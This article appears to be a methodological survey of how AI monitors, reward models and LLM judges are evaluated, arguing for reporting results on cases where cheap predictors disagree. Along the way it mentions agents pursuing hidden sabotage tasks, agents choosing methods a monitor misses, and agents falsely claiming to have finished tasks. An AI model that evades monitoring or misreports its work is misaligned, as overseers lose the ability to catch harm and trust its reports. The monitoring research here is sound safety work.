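# Evaluating AI monitors on the cases where simple predictors disagree

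## What is measured, and how easy cases dominate an average

An AI monitor is a system that reads an AI's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flags harmful or unauthorised behaviour. AI companies run monitors over their agents, which write code and operate computers with little human attention to any single step. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would likely have caught the activity if it had been running.

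People gain confidence in a monitor by running it on cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. They usually report the result as one average over the whole test set. If most of the cases are easy, that average mostly reflects how the monitor does on easy cases. One proposed remedy is to run a few simple predictors on the same cases, such as a rule on text length, a keyword list and a small language model, and then examine how the monitor does on the cases where they disagree.

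### Monitors, reward models and judges

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as any trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model. An action-only monitor reads the agent's tool calls and their results. A chain-of-thought monitor also reads the reasoning that the agent writes out before it acts. A probe is a small classifier that reads the agent's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Many monitors produce a score instead of a verdict. The language-model monitors tested in *Telling FIBS*, for example, rated the suspiciousness of each step of an agent's work from 0 to 100. The operator picks a threshold and treats every score above it as an alarm.

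With the threshold in place, two rates describe the monitor. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can only raise them, so neither number means much without the other. AUROC avoids the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ordering. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve of recall against false-positive rate as the threshold moves.)

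To get cases with known answers, Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden second task that the user had not asked for. They labelled every step from the agent's first move on the hidden task onwards as positive, and all earlier steps and every step of the honest runs as negative. On SHADE-Arena, a collection of such sabotage scenarios, their best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest action-only text monitor. Companies publish similar figures. Davies and Bearman want each developer to report the proportion of harmful behaviours that evade its monitor (one minus recall), but they found no standard benchmark or configuration that would let readers compare developers' figures.

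A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or to pick the best of several outputs. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or an automatic check has marked the better one. If the two answers get scores r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the probability that the first is better is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), which depends only on the difference between the scores. The simplest test is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer has the higher score. The reward model benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) also includes a stricter test, best-of-N accuracy, in which the right answer has to outscore three wrong ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses four answers per prompt for most of the benchmark, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%.

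A judge is a language model instructed to grade an output or choose the better of two. People check judges against human labels. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, the judge agreed with human annotators on 92.67% of 300 answers. Judges look less reliable on other tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four evaluators on the same 2,160 agent runs, and in 20.1% of the runs the judge was the only evaluator to pass the agent. It also cites a study of 9,876 runs on the same benchmark, in which judges detected failed runs with an AUROC of at most 0.65.

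Averages work the same way for all these systems, since each system's verdicts are compared with reference labels. The experimental findings transfer less well between them, because in a pairwise test one answer is always better, whereas a monitor has to assess each transcript by itself, and most transcripts contain nothing wrong.

### How stratum sizes set the average

A simple predictor guesses a case's label from a basic feature of the case. The evaluator runs several of these predictors over a pool of cases and sorts the cases into strata, which are groups defined by a rule fixed before scoring. Cases on which all the predictors give the same answer, right or wrong, are agreed cases. The rest are disputed cases.

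An invented example has 100,000 transcripts, three simple predictors, and two monitors, M and N. The monitors give the same verdicts except on the split cases, where the predictors disagree. M is wrong on 25% of the split cases and N on 15%.

| Answers of the cheap predictors | Cases | Harmful | M's misses | M's false alarms | M's accuracy | N's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "harmless" | 90,000 | 90 | 60 | 120 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
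| Split | 8,000 | 1,200 | 240 | 1,760 | 75% | 85% |
| All "harmful" | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| Whole pool | 100,000 | 3,090 | 390 | 1,890 | 97.72% | 98.52% |

Overall accuracy is the sum of the stratum accuracies, each weighted by the stratum's share of the pool. This is only counting: the correct verdicts in the pool are the correct verdicts in each stratum added together. With w for a stratum's share and A for accuracy within it,

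overall accuracy = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃

and for M that gives 0.90 × 99.8 + 0.08 × 75 + 0.02 × 95 = 89.82 + 6.00 + 1.90 = 97.72. Nearly 90 of M's points come from transcripts that three crude rules had already agreed to call harmless.

N makes 800 fewer mistakes than M, all of them on the disputed cases. This is a gap of 10 points on those cases but only 0.8 points in the overall score, because disputed cases make up 8% of the total. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), a paper on learning from few labels, uses the same calculation in reverse. Restricting the comparison to the region where candidate classifiers disagree can multiply the difference in error between two classifiers by one over the region's probability. Here that factor is 1/0.08, or 12.5, which converts the overall gap of 0.8 points back to 10.

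This doesn't make the average wrong. If every mistake is equally bad, 800 mistakes in 100,000 should count for 0.8 points. A third monitor could match N on the disputed cases and lose the whole advantage by raising 800 extra false alarms among the 90,000 easy ones. That is fewer than one in a hundred, but the people who have to read those alarms would be right to object. This monitor and M would have the same score, though, so an evaluator who sees only the score could not tell whether the disputed cases or the easy ones need attention.

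Part of the difficulty is that harm is rare, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have 96.91% accuracy on this pool. A rule that flagged only the transcripts that all three simple predictors label harmful would have 98.51% accuracy, which is higher than M's and 0.01 percentage points below N's. That rule would catch 1,800 of the 3,090 harmful transcripts, or 58%, while M catches 2,700, or 87%. This difference is obvious from recall, which is a good reason to prefer recall and false-positive rate to accuracy.

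Recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC are also weighted sums, but with different weights. For recall, each stratum is weighted by its share of the harmful cases, which is 58% for the transcripts that all three predictors call harmful, 39% for the disputed ones and 3% for those that all three call harmless. M's recall of 87% combines 95%, 80% and 33% on these strata. For the false-positive rate, 93% of the weight is on transcripts that all three call harmless, so M's rate is under 2% overall but about 26% on the disputed cases. AUROC is an average over pairs of one harmful and one harmless transcript, and both come from the disputed stratum in fewer than 3% of pairs. Giving each transcript a low, middle or high score based only on its stratum, without using a monitor, yields an AUROC of 0.969 on this pool, which makes an AUROC of 0.98 look less impressive. The headline figures for SHADE-Arena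 don't show how well simple predictors would do there.

Every average uses weights that someone chose, if only by deciding what to collect. Malik and colleagues weight their six subject domains equally, although one has 495 prompts and another 160. The top reward model on their leaderboard scores 84.1 overall, with 98.4 on staying on topic and 66.3 on following precise instructions. Weighting the six scores by number of prompts would raise its overall score to about 88.7, a change more than twice the gap between first and second place.

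### Where the idea comes from

Choosing cases by disagreement began as a way to train classifiers with fewer labels. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several models, the committee, on the same labelled examples, then requesting the next label for an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. Its simplest illustration is the game of high-low, in which a learner must find a hidden number between 0 and 1 and is told only whether each guess is too high or too low. The answers confine the number to an interval, and once that interval is small, most random guesses fall outside it and teach the learner nothing new. A guess in the middle always halves the interval. In realistic models nobody can compute where the middle is, but an input that splits the committee evenly is a usable estimate of it.

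Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, used a yes-or-no version of the rule. The learner starts with a fixed class of candidate classifiers and discards any that contradicts a label it has seen. It then asks for the label of a new case only if two of the remaining candidates disagree about it. They called these cases the region of uncertainty; later writers mostly call them the region of disagreement. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, describes this as the least one can expect from a reasonable learner of this kind, since it avoids requesting labels it could infer but doesn't try to rank the remaining cases.

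The complaint about easy examples has a different source, computer vision. An object detector examines many regions of an image, nearly all of them background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports up to 100,000 background examples for each object in older detectors, and about 70 in newer designs. The standard remedy is hard-example mining, which means running the detector, collecting the background regions it mistakes for objects, and training on those. The paper traces this method to Sung and Poggio's work on face detection in the mid-1990s. Its own version computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, for every candidate region in an image and trains only on the regions with the highest loss. On one standard network, this raised mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, by 2.4 points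 over the sampling heuristic then in use.

Hard-example mining selects cases by their loss, which can't be computed without labels, so it saves computation but no labelling, whereas query by committee can select cases for testing before anyone has labelled them. The proposal to test monitors on disputed cases takes the diagnosis that easy cases dominate an average from computer vision and its selection method from query by committee, though neither tradition was about testing a finished system.

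### Why agreement is safe with a perfect candidate, and not otherwise

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner assumed that the labels contain no noise and that the true classifier is among the candidates. Under these assumptions, skipping agreed cases loses no information. The true classifier never contradicts a label, so the learner never discards it, and any answer that all the remaining candidates share must be correct. Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019) explain in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* that the rule skips only cases whose labels the learner can already infer perfectly. Every mistake by a remaining candidate therefore lies inside the region of disagreement, so its error rate cannot exceed the size of that region, or 8% if the disputed stratum is 8% of cases.

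We can't make that assumption about length rules and keyword lists. In the invented pool, all three predictors wrongly agree that 90 harmful transcripts are harmless and that 200 harmless ones are harmful, so none of them is perfect. The learner also drops candidates when labels contradict them, whereas the simple predictors stay the same however often they fail. M is not one of the candidates either, so even if we had a limit on a keyword list's errors, it would not limit M's errors. If the set did contain a perfect predictor, its answers could serve as labels for checking M on the agreed cases, but there would then be no reason to test M, since the simple predictor could replace it.

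Later theory drops the assumption that one candidate is perfect. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014), in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, point out that in this harder setting usually no candidate fits every label. Their algorithm therefore keeps a set of candidates that contains the best one with high probability. The learner ends up with a classifier about as good as the best one available, which may still be poor. Even when all the candidates in the set agree on an answer, it may be wrong.

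Cohn and colleagues also showed how selection can go wrong when the stand-in for disagreement is too narrow. They trained a neural network to learn a pattern made of two separate triangles, requesting new labels wherever its output was neither clearly yes nor clearly no. In one run, the initial random sample contained no positive example from the right-hand triangle, so the network's output there was a clear no. After ten rounds of labeling, it had refined its outline of the left triangle but still missed the right one. To address this, they trained two networks, one to classify as little as possible as positive and the other as much as possible, and requested labels where the two differed. Selecting cases where three simple predictors disagree has the same weakness as using the single network if all three miss the same kind of harm.

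### Three versions of the proposal

The advice to look at the disputed cases can mean three things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

The most extreme version is to measure only the disputed cases. This works perfectly for M and N, but only because N was constructed to be identical to M on all the other cases. It leaves out 150 of M's 390 misses and 1,890 of the 3,090 harmful transcripts. Accuracy is also still a poor measure on the disputed cases. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 85% on them, the same as N and ten points above M, although M catches 960 of the 1,200 harmful transcripts there. In general, this version works only if the monitors being compared do about equally well on the agreed cases, and evaluators would have to know that without measuring it.

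A more moderate approach is to label a larger share of the disputed cases while still labelling some of the others. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the pool contains about 80 disputed ones, of which about 12 are harmful, so the estimate of recall on disputed cases would depend on only those 12. If half the labels went to disputed cases instead, the sample would contain 500 of them, about 75 of them harmful. Disputed cases would then be overrepresented, so the evaluator would have to reweight the results to estimate the overall score, a problem that researchers study under the name "active testing". Whether the extra precision justifies the added work depends on how much the monitor's errors differ between disputed cases and the rest.

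Vision researchers have faced the same choice in training. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) compares hard-example mining, which discards the easy examples, with a loss function that keeps them but reduces their influence. The detector trained with that loss function scored 3.2 points higher in average precision. This favours weighting hard cases more heavily over using only hard cases, but the result is about training image detectors and is at most a hint about testing monitors.

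The mildest version keeps the full test set and reports the disputed cases separately, alongside the overall score. The only claim is that readers learn something from 75% and 85% that they can't learn from 97.72% and 98.52%. This claim could be false for a given set of predictors. If their disagreements were unrelated to how difficult cases are for M, M would score about 97.7% in every stratum, and the breakdown would add no information.

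## Checking whether the average hides anything

Before collecting new labels, an evaluator can use those already in the test set to check whether breaking down the average would add information. The evaluator scores the simple predictors on the test set and compares them with the monitor, then scores the monitor on a group of harder cases to see how far its performance falls.

### Comparing the monitor with cheap predictors

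The comparison is fair only at the same false-positive rate. In the invented pool, M's recall is 29 points higher than that of the rule that flags a transcript only when all three predictors flag it, but M raises 1,890 false alarms and the rule only 200. If the rule also flags a random quarter of the transcripts on which the predictors disagree, it raises 1,900 false alarms, about as many as M, and its recall rises to 68%. M's advantage over three crude predictors is therefore about 19 points of recall.

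If a simple predictor does nearly as well as the monitor, the test may contain cues that give away the label. For example, the harmful transcripts might all come from one source and run longer than the rest, so a rule based on length would find them. (A later section covers predictors that do well without reading the answer.) Alternatively, the task may be just as simple in real use, in which case the simple predictor could replace the monitor. The evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from the test set alone, and needs cases from elsewhere or cases in which the cue suggests the wrong label.

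If the simple predictors do much worse than the monitor, the monitor must be using information that they lack. This is a good sign about the test set, but the monitor's average score may still combine areas where it does well with areas where it does poorly.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ran a check of this kind in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes use the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the AI's answer could lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. The main probe reached an average AUROC of 0.916.

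To see how much of this could be explained by vocabulary alone, the team trained a classifier on word statistics from the same synthetic examples. It used TF-IDF, which represents a text as a list of word weights and gives high weights to words that are frequent in that text but rare in the collection. A support vector machine then separated high-stakes from low-stakes texts by the widest margin. The team also tried plain word counts and logistic regression, and kept the combination that worked best. The resulting classifier still did significantly worse than the probe on the outside datasets, so these surface cues were not enough to solve the test.

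The word classifier had a difficult task, though. The team had already removed training examples whose labels were obvious from words like "minor" or "trivial", and the test texts came from different sources than the training texts. The classifier might have done better if it had trained on some texts from the test sources, as the probe did after training on as few as 32 of them. Anyone checking a test set for such giveaways should probably train the simple predictor on a held-out part of that set.

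The probe can still react to individual words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its answer when McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency". The average also hides considerable variation between datasets. The probe did worse than every language-model monitor in the comparison on the mental-health dataset, but only the largest of them beat it on one set of provocative prompts. The average excludes borderline conversations because the team dropped the cases that GPT-4o, which supplied the labels, rated as ambiguous.

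### How far judges fall on OSReward-Hard

If a score falls sharply on harder cases, the overall score averages two quite different performances. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example. It tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents, which operate websites, phones and desktop software. The judge reads the task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots, then decides whether the agent completed the task.

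Three people independently labelled each of 1,128 runs, and all three agreed on 75% of them. Two senior reviewers settled the rest, and the team discarded 109 runs with quality problems, which left 1,019. The hard set, OSReward-Hard, contains 284 of these, mostly runs on which the annotators had disagreed. Senior reviewers rechecked 373 candidates and corrected 18 labels. They returned 89 runs to the full set, either because the disagreement didn't reflect real difficulty or to keep the intended mix of platforms and outcomes. Since this selection relied on human disagreement, which takes far more work to obtain than a keyword list, the results support testing on hard cases in general but don't show that simple predictors can find them.

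The best judges score about 90% on the full set, and the average over all 27 is 84%. On the hard set the average is 52%, and every judge scores 20 to 43 points lower than on the full set. Subtracting the hard runs from the full set leaves 735 runs, on which the average judge scores about 96%. The top judge, Claude Opus 4.8, made 105 mistakes, 86 of them on the hard runs. The hard set has only 284 runs, so chance could move a score near 70% by about five points in either direction. That is too little to explain a 20-point fall, but it could easily change the order of the top three judges.

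Sun and colleagues also raised the share of failures from 57% in the full set to 70% in the hard set, because they wanted to expose how easily judges accept false successes, runs in which the agent claims to have finished but hasn't. This makes raw accuracy misleading. A judge that rejected every run without reading it would get 198 of the 284 hard runs right (69.7%), the same number as Claude Opus 4.8. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught, gives that judge 50%.

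| Judge | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard set | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 57.0% | 86.0% | 44.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 50.2% |
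| Rejects every run | 56.8% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

By accuracy, GPT-5.2 ranks fifteenth on the full set and joint fourth on the hard set. It reaches joint fourth by rejecting most runs, including seven in ten of the successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 4 points behind it on accuracy but 14 points ahead on balanced accuracy.

Most of the drop in accuracy is still real, since balanced accuracy also falls, by 19 to 34 points. To estimate how much the new class balance contributed, we can take each judge's accuracy on successes and on failures in the hard runs and weight the two by the full set's mix. The average accuracy would then be about 57% instead of 52%, so the change in mix accounts for roughly 5 of the 32 points lost.

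Judges' errors are also easier to diagnose on the hard set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches 80% of failures on the full set but fewer than half on the hard set, where it still accepts nine in ten successes. Removing the written record of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, compared with 5–7% for altering which screenshots the judge saw or how they were marked. Judges depend mainly on the agent's own account, so a confident false claim can mislead them.

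### Easy and hard splits in RubricEval

Disagreement between models can also sort cases by difficulty, and more cheaply than disagreement between people. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, studied judges that receive an instruction, a response and a single criterion, and decide whether the response meets it. The team sorted the cases in three rounds:

1. Four judge models checked all the criteria for a response in one go. The team discarded every criterion on which the four agreed.
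2. The same four models considered each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, the case went into the Easy split, which has 2,034 cases.
3. If they still disagreed, two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their explanations and ruled on the case. Where both gave the same ruling, the case went into the Hard split, which has 1,452 cases. The team discarded the others.

All four models tested on both splits had lower balanced accuracy on the Hard split than on the Easy split. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 84.4% to 56.0%, Qwen3-235B from 89.9% to 63.9%, o3-mini from 87.2% to 70.2%, and gpt-oss-120b from 89.6% to 75.9%. Because these are balanced accuracies, a different mix of positive and negative labels can't explain the drops. The gap between the best and worst models also grew, from less than six points on the Easy split to about 20 on the Hard split, and Qwen3-235B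 dropped from first place to third.

Part of this fall comes from how the cases were selected. When four judges split on a case, at least one is wrong, so they can't average more than 75% on such cases, and similar models will probably have trouble with them too. The labels are also less certain. On disputed cases that people had labelled, when the two extra models agreed on a ruling, they were right 85.4% of the time. If the same holds for the Hard split, about one label in seven is wrong, and even a perfect judge would score only about 85%. o3, which helped set the labels, has the top score on that split, 84.8%.

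The cases in the "Easy" split are only relatively easy, since all of them caused disagreement in the first round. Pan and colleagues discarded the cases on which the models agreed immediately, so their two splits can't be combined to estimate how a judge would do on ordinary work. An evaluator who also wants an overall score has to keep some of the cases that produce immediate agreement.

### A hard subset that was barely harder

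Filtering for difficulty doesn't always work. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEDPRMBENCH*, tested models that check medical reasoning step by step. The team inserted errors into 6,500 chains of reasoning and had physicians review them. They then built a hard subset of 700 chains with four filters:

- Each wrong step contains only one type of error.
- GPT-4o-mini failed to answer the original medical question in all eight attempts.
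- The inserted error leaves the final answer unchanged.
- Among the chains that pass the other filters, these 700 have the lowest severity scores, which a formula assigns.

On average, nine leading models lost only 1.5 points on the subset, even though all four methods sound like sensible ways to find subtle errors. The score is the mean of two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps. F1 combines the share of such steps that the model finds with the share of its findings that are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell the most, by 3.5 points, GPT-5.4 fell from 75.4 to 72.8, and DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't change. Zheng and colleagues call the subset "not a uniformly harder split".

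A small fall could mean the models do about equally well everywhere, or that the filters missed the difficult cases. The second explanation seems more likely. GPT-4o-mini's failures show that a question is hard to answer, but noticing an inserted error is a different task. In OSReward and RubricEval, people or models had disagreed about the same judgement the judge had to make. Evaluators who pick simple predictors should therefore have them guess the monitor's own label, not some other sign of difficulty.

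Grouping the chains by type of error also gives differences much larger than 1.5 points. The same nine models average 64.5 on chains with redundant steps and 74.6 on chains that wrongly dismiss alternative explanations. A checker that the team trained on its own data scores 86.6 overall and catches 97.5% of the steps with wrong quantities. But it catches only 53.4% of the steps that skip a prerequisite, such as testing kidney function before giving a contrast agent, and 68.8% of those that leave out a safety check. A small fall on one hard subset is therefore weak evidence that an average hides nothing, and it's worth dividing the cases in at least one other way.

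### When the whole test set becomes too easy

A test set can also become saturated as systems improve, with so few mistakes left that differences between the best models are hard to measure. By 2025, for example, the leading reward models had pairwise accuracy above 95% on the first version of RewardBench, from 2024. Wrong labels can account for a good part of the mistakes that remain. Choosing the difficult cases from a saturated set helps only if it still contains enough of them.

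Malik and colleagues replaced the original RewardBench in 2025 with RewardBench 2, which has new and more difficult prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on the new version. But it also uses the stricter format with four answers per prompt, which lowers scores by itself. A reward model that prefers the right answer to any given wrong one 90% of the time would beat three wrong answers only 73% of the time if the three comparisons were independent (0.9³ = 0.729). They aren't fully independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the format could still account for a substantial part of the 20 points. As with the class balance in OSReward-Hard, an evaluator should work out how much a change of format would lower the score before concluding that the cases are harder.

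### Rare failures and broad averages

One view is that finding a kind of harm the monitor mostly misses teaches more than raising recall from 95% to 99% on a broad test set. A group of similar failures usually suggests what to change, while four more catches per hundred harmful cases may not. After finding that judges accept too many false successes, Sun and colleagues gave their own judge a final round of training on about 3,100 runs, most of them false successes. This made the judge catch more failures but also reject more successes, and it hardly changed how well the judge told the two apart overall.

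The mix of cases can also shift towards whatever the monitor misses. An agent that is trying to avoid detection will prefer methods the monitor doesn't catch. An agent trained with rewards from a lenient judge might do the same, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. A type of harm that makes up 1% of harmful cases today could become most of them, and recall on today's broad set would give no sign of this.

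The counterargument is that the broad set represents what users actually encounter. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the misses, which means about 124 more catches in a pool with 3,090 harmful transcripts, like the invented one. In that pool, M does worst on the transcripts that all three simple predictors classify as harmless. It misses 60 of the 90 harmful ones there, so fixing every miss would add only 60 catches. A long enough search will also find a set of failures for almost any monitor. The failure rate on such a set depends on the search, and nobody can say how much harm the cases represent without some estimate of how common they are.

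OSReward shows what is at stake between these views. Gemini 3 Flash costs about a fortieth as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and is 2.7 points less accurate on the full set. It is 12.7 points less accurate on the hard set but slightly ahead on the remaining 735 runs, with 98.6% against 97.4% (calculated by subtraction). The cheaper judge therefore seems at least as good for sorting routine runs. Someone who expects many convincing but false claims of success has a reason to pay for Claude Opus 4.8, because it catches 70% of the hard failures and Gemini 3 Flash catches 44%.

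## Choosing the cheap predictors and drawing the strata

An evaluator can build a hard set by comparing one simple predictor with the labels and keeping the cases it gets wrong, or by running several predictors and keeping the cases on which they disagree. The second method requires no labels. Researchers tend to call either set "hard", but the two can have few cases in common. A system can also score well on one predictor's mistakes by giving the opposite of that predictor's answer, so it helps to decide which set to build before picking the predictors.

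### Keeping the cases one predictor gets wrong

This practice became common in research on natural language inference. Each test case has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the system must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each type.

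In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses. The task is to judge how a hypothesis relates to a premise, yet the classifier labelled 67% of SNLI test cases correctly without seeing the premise, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. It could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use different wording for each label. They often contradicted a premise by writing "nobody" or "no", and made a statement that followed from it by, for example, replacing "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or a purpose.

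The team then put the cases the classifier got wrong in a Hard set and the rest in an Easy set. Three leading models scored 85–87% on the full test set, 92–93% on Easy and 69–73% on Hard.

Gururangan and colleagues saw that removing the easy cases can create a new cue. If an evaluator removes the contradictions that contain "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so its presence becomes evidence against contradiction. They thought it might be better to balance such cues across the labels, and they released the Hard set for use alongside the original test set.

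A case that defeats one simple predictor may still be easy for another. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made an artificial version of SNLI with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Only the two words together reveal the label, so a classifier that reads one sentence can't beat chance, while one that reads both can get everything right without understanding either. They found a milder version of this in the real data. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The added noun solved 15% of the supposedly hard cases. For example, "camera" helped the classifier recognise "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, since children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it.

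A monitor that scores well on disputed cases may still be relying on a cue that none of the predictors covers. Having language models write the test cases doesn't avoid this problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on cases that GPT-4 wrote.

### How reversing a cue earns a high score

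With only two possible labels, the opposite of a rule is right wherever the rule is wrong. On a set made up entirely of the rule's mistakes, its opposite would therefore score 100%. (SNLI has three labels, so knowing that one guess is wrong still leaves two options.)

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test for reward models, has a right answer and a wrong one for each of its 1,327 prompts. The two can differ by a single word, as when the wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat mentions quantum entanglement instead of superposition. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal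 ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the three hard ones. In the Schrödinger example, one reward model scored the right answer 4.48, the version with one word changed 4.47, and a longer wrong answer 4.66.

A rule that always picks the more elaborate answer gets every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong, and the opposite rule does the reverse. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) tested a method for removing style bias from a reward model by giving some training pairs more weight than others. For comparison, it also tried weights based only on length, which gave a pair less weight the longer its preferred answer was relative to the rejected one. Training with these weights came close to producing the opposite rule by accident.

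| Rule or reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the more elaborate answer | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always picks the plainer answer | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, length-only weights | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 61.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

The length-only weights mostly replaced one bias with another. The model improved by 30 points on the hard comparisons but did worse when the right answer was longer, which the hard comparisons alone would not reveal. The normal comparisons, where style can't help, show that it had also become slightly worse at judging content. Its score on RewardBench 2, which has different prompts and answers, fell from 74.0 to 64.6.

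The bias reversed because of how the weights are calculated. The weight becomes negative once the preferred answer's length advantage is more than about 0.4 standard deviations above average, and Wang and colleagues handle negative weights by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The model therefore learned from many pairs whose labels had been switched to favour the shorter answer. This was a single training run with untuned weights, so a gentler length correction might well do better. Still, the result shows that a reward model can improve greatly on the cases a heuristic gets wrong while becoming worse overall, so the score on those cases is not enough to judge it by.

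The Skywork model in the last row is a real improvement, scoring above 90 on all three kinds of comparison. Its developers trained it on a much larger, carefully selected set of preferences.

### Keeping the cases on which several predictors disagree

When two yes-or-no predictors disagree, exactly one of them is right, so reversing the answers of one gives the answers of the other. If each is right on about half of the disputed cases, a monitor that copies or reverses either one will score about 50% on those cases. But if one predictor is right on 80% of them, a monitor that copies it will also score 80%. An evaluator should therefore work out the best score possible on the disputed cases using only the predictors' votes, and report it next to the monitor's score.

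The two kinds of hard set may not overlap. *HypoNLI* (2020) built a hard set for language inference from cases in which every surface pattern pointed away from the correct label. If the only labels are harmful and harmless, predictors that are all wrong must agree, so a set built this way would contain no disputed cases. In the invented pool, the 90 harmful transcripts that all three predictors pass would belong in such a set.

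The cases one predictor gets wrong aren't necessarily difficult for a stronger system. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined judges that try to identify the turn at which an agent's run went wrong. On a benchmark of 163 failed runs, GPT-4.1 and a word classifier that read one turn at a time each found the right turn in 82 runs, but both were right on only 36. GPT-4.1 was right on 57% of the runs the classifier got wrong and 44% of those it got right. With a sample this small, that gap could be due to chance, but the runs the classifier got wrong were clearly not much harder for GPT-4.1.

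This is probably because the benchmark contains both errors that researchers inserted and errors that agents made themselves. The classifier found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. The classifier had probably learned to recognize wording introduced by the insertion, although the two sets of errors also came from different kinds of task.

Disagreement between predictors is therefore harder to exploit by reversing a cue. But whether the disputed cases are difficult for the monitor depends on which predictors the evaluator picks.

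### Where to find candidates

A good candidate predictor beats chance but makes many mistakes, and its mistakes should differ from those of the other predictors. Several cues are well known for reward models. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) addresses length, agreeable tone and sycophancy together, using detectors that range from simple rules to language models. Length alone is a weak but usable predictor. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

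*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second model checks that the code matches the pattern's description. The pipeline keeps a rule only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. Because the surviving rules are already code, they can serve directly as simple predictors.

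On RewardBench 2, nine of the ten top rules for the Focus subset, which tests staying on topic, concerned length or formatting rather than particular words. The best cue was an apologetic refusal for Safety and Markdown headings for Factuality. None of the 95 candidate rules was kept for the subset on following precise instructions. The leading reward model does far better on Focus than on precise instructions. This is consistent with surface cues making a subset easier, but two subsets are weak evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava note that finding no rules may mean only that short pieces of code can't express the cues that exist.

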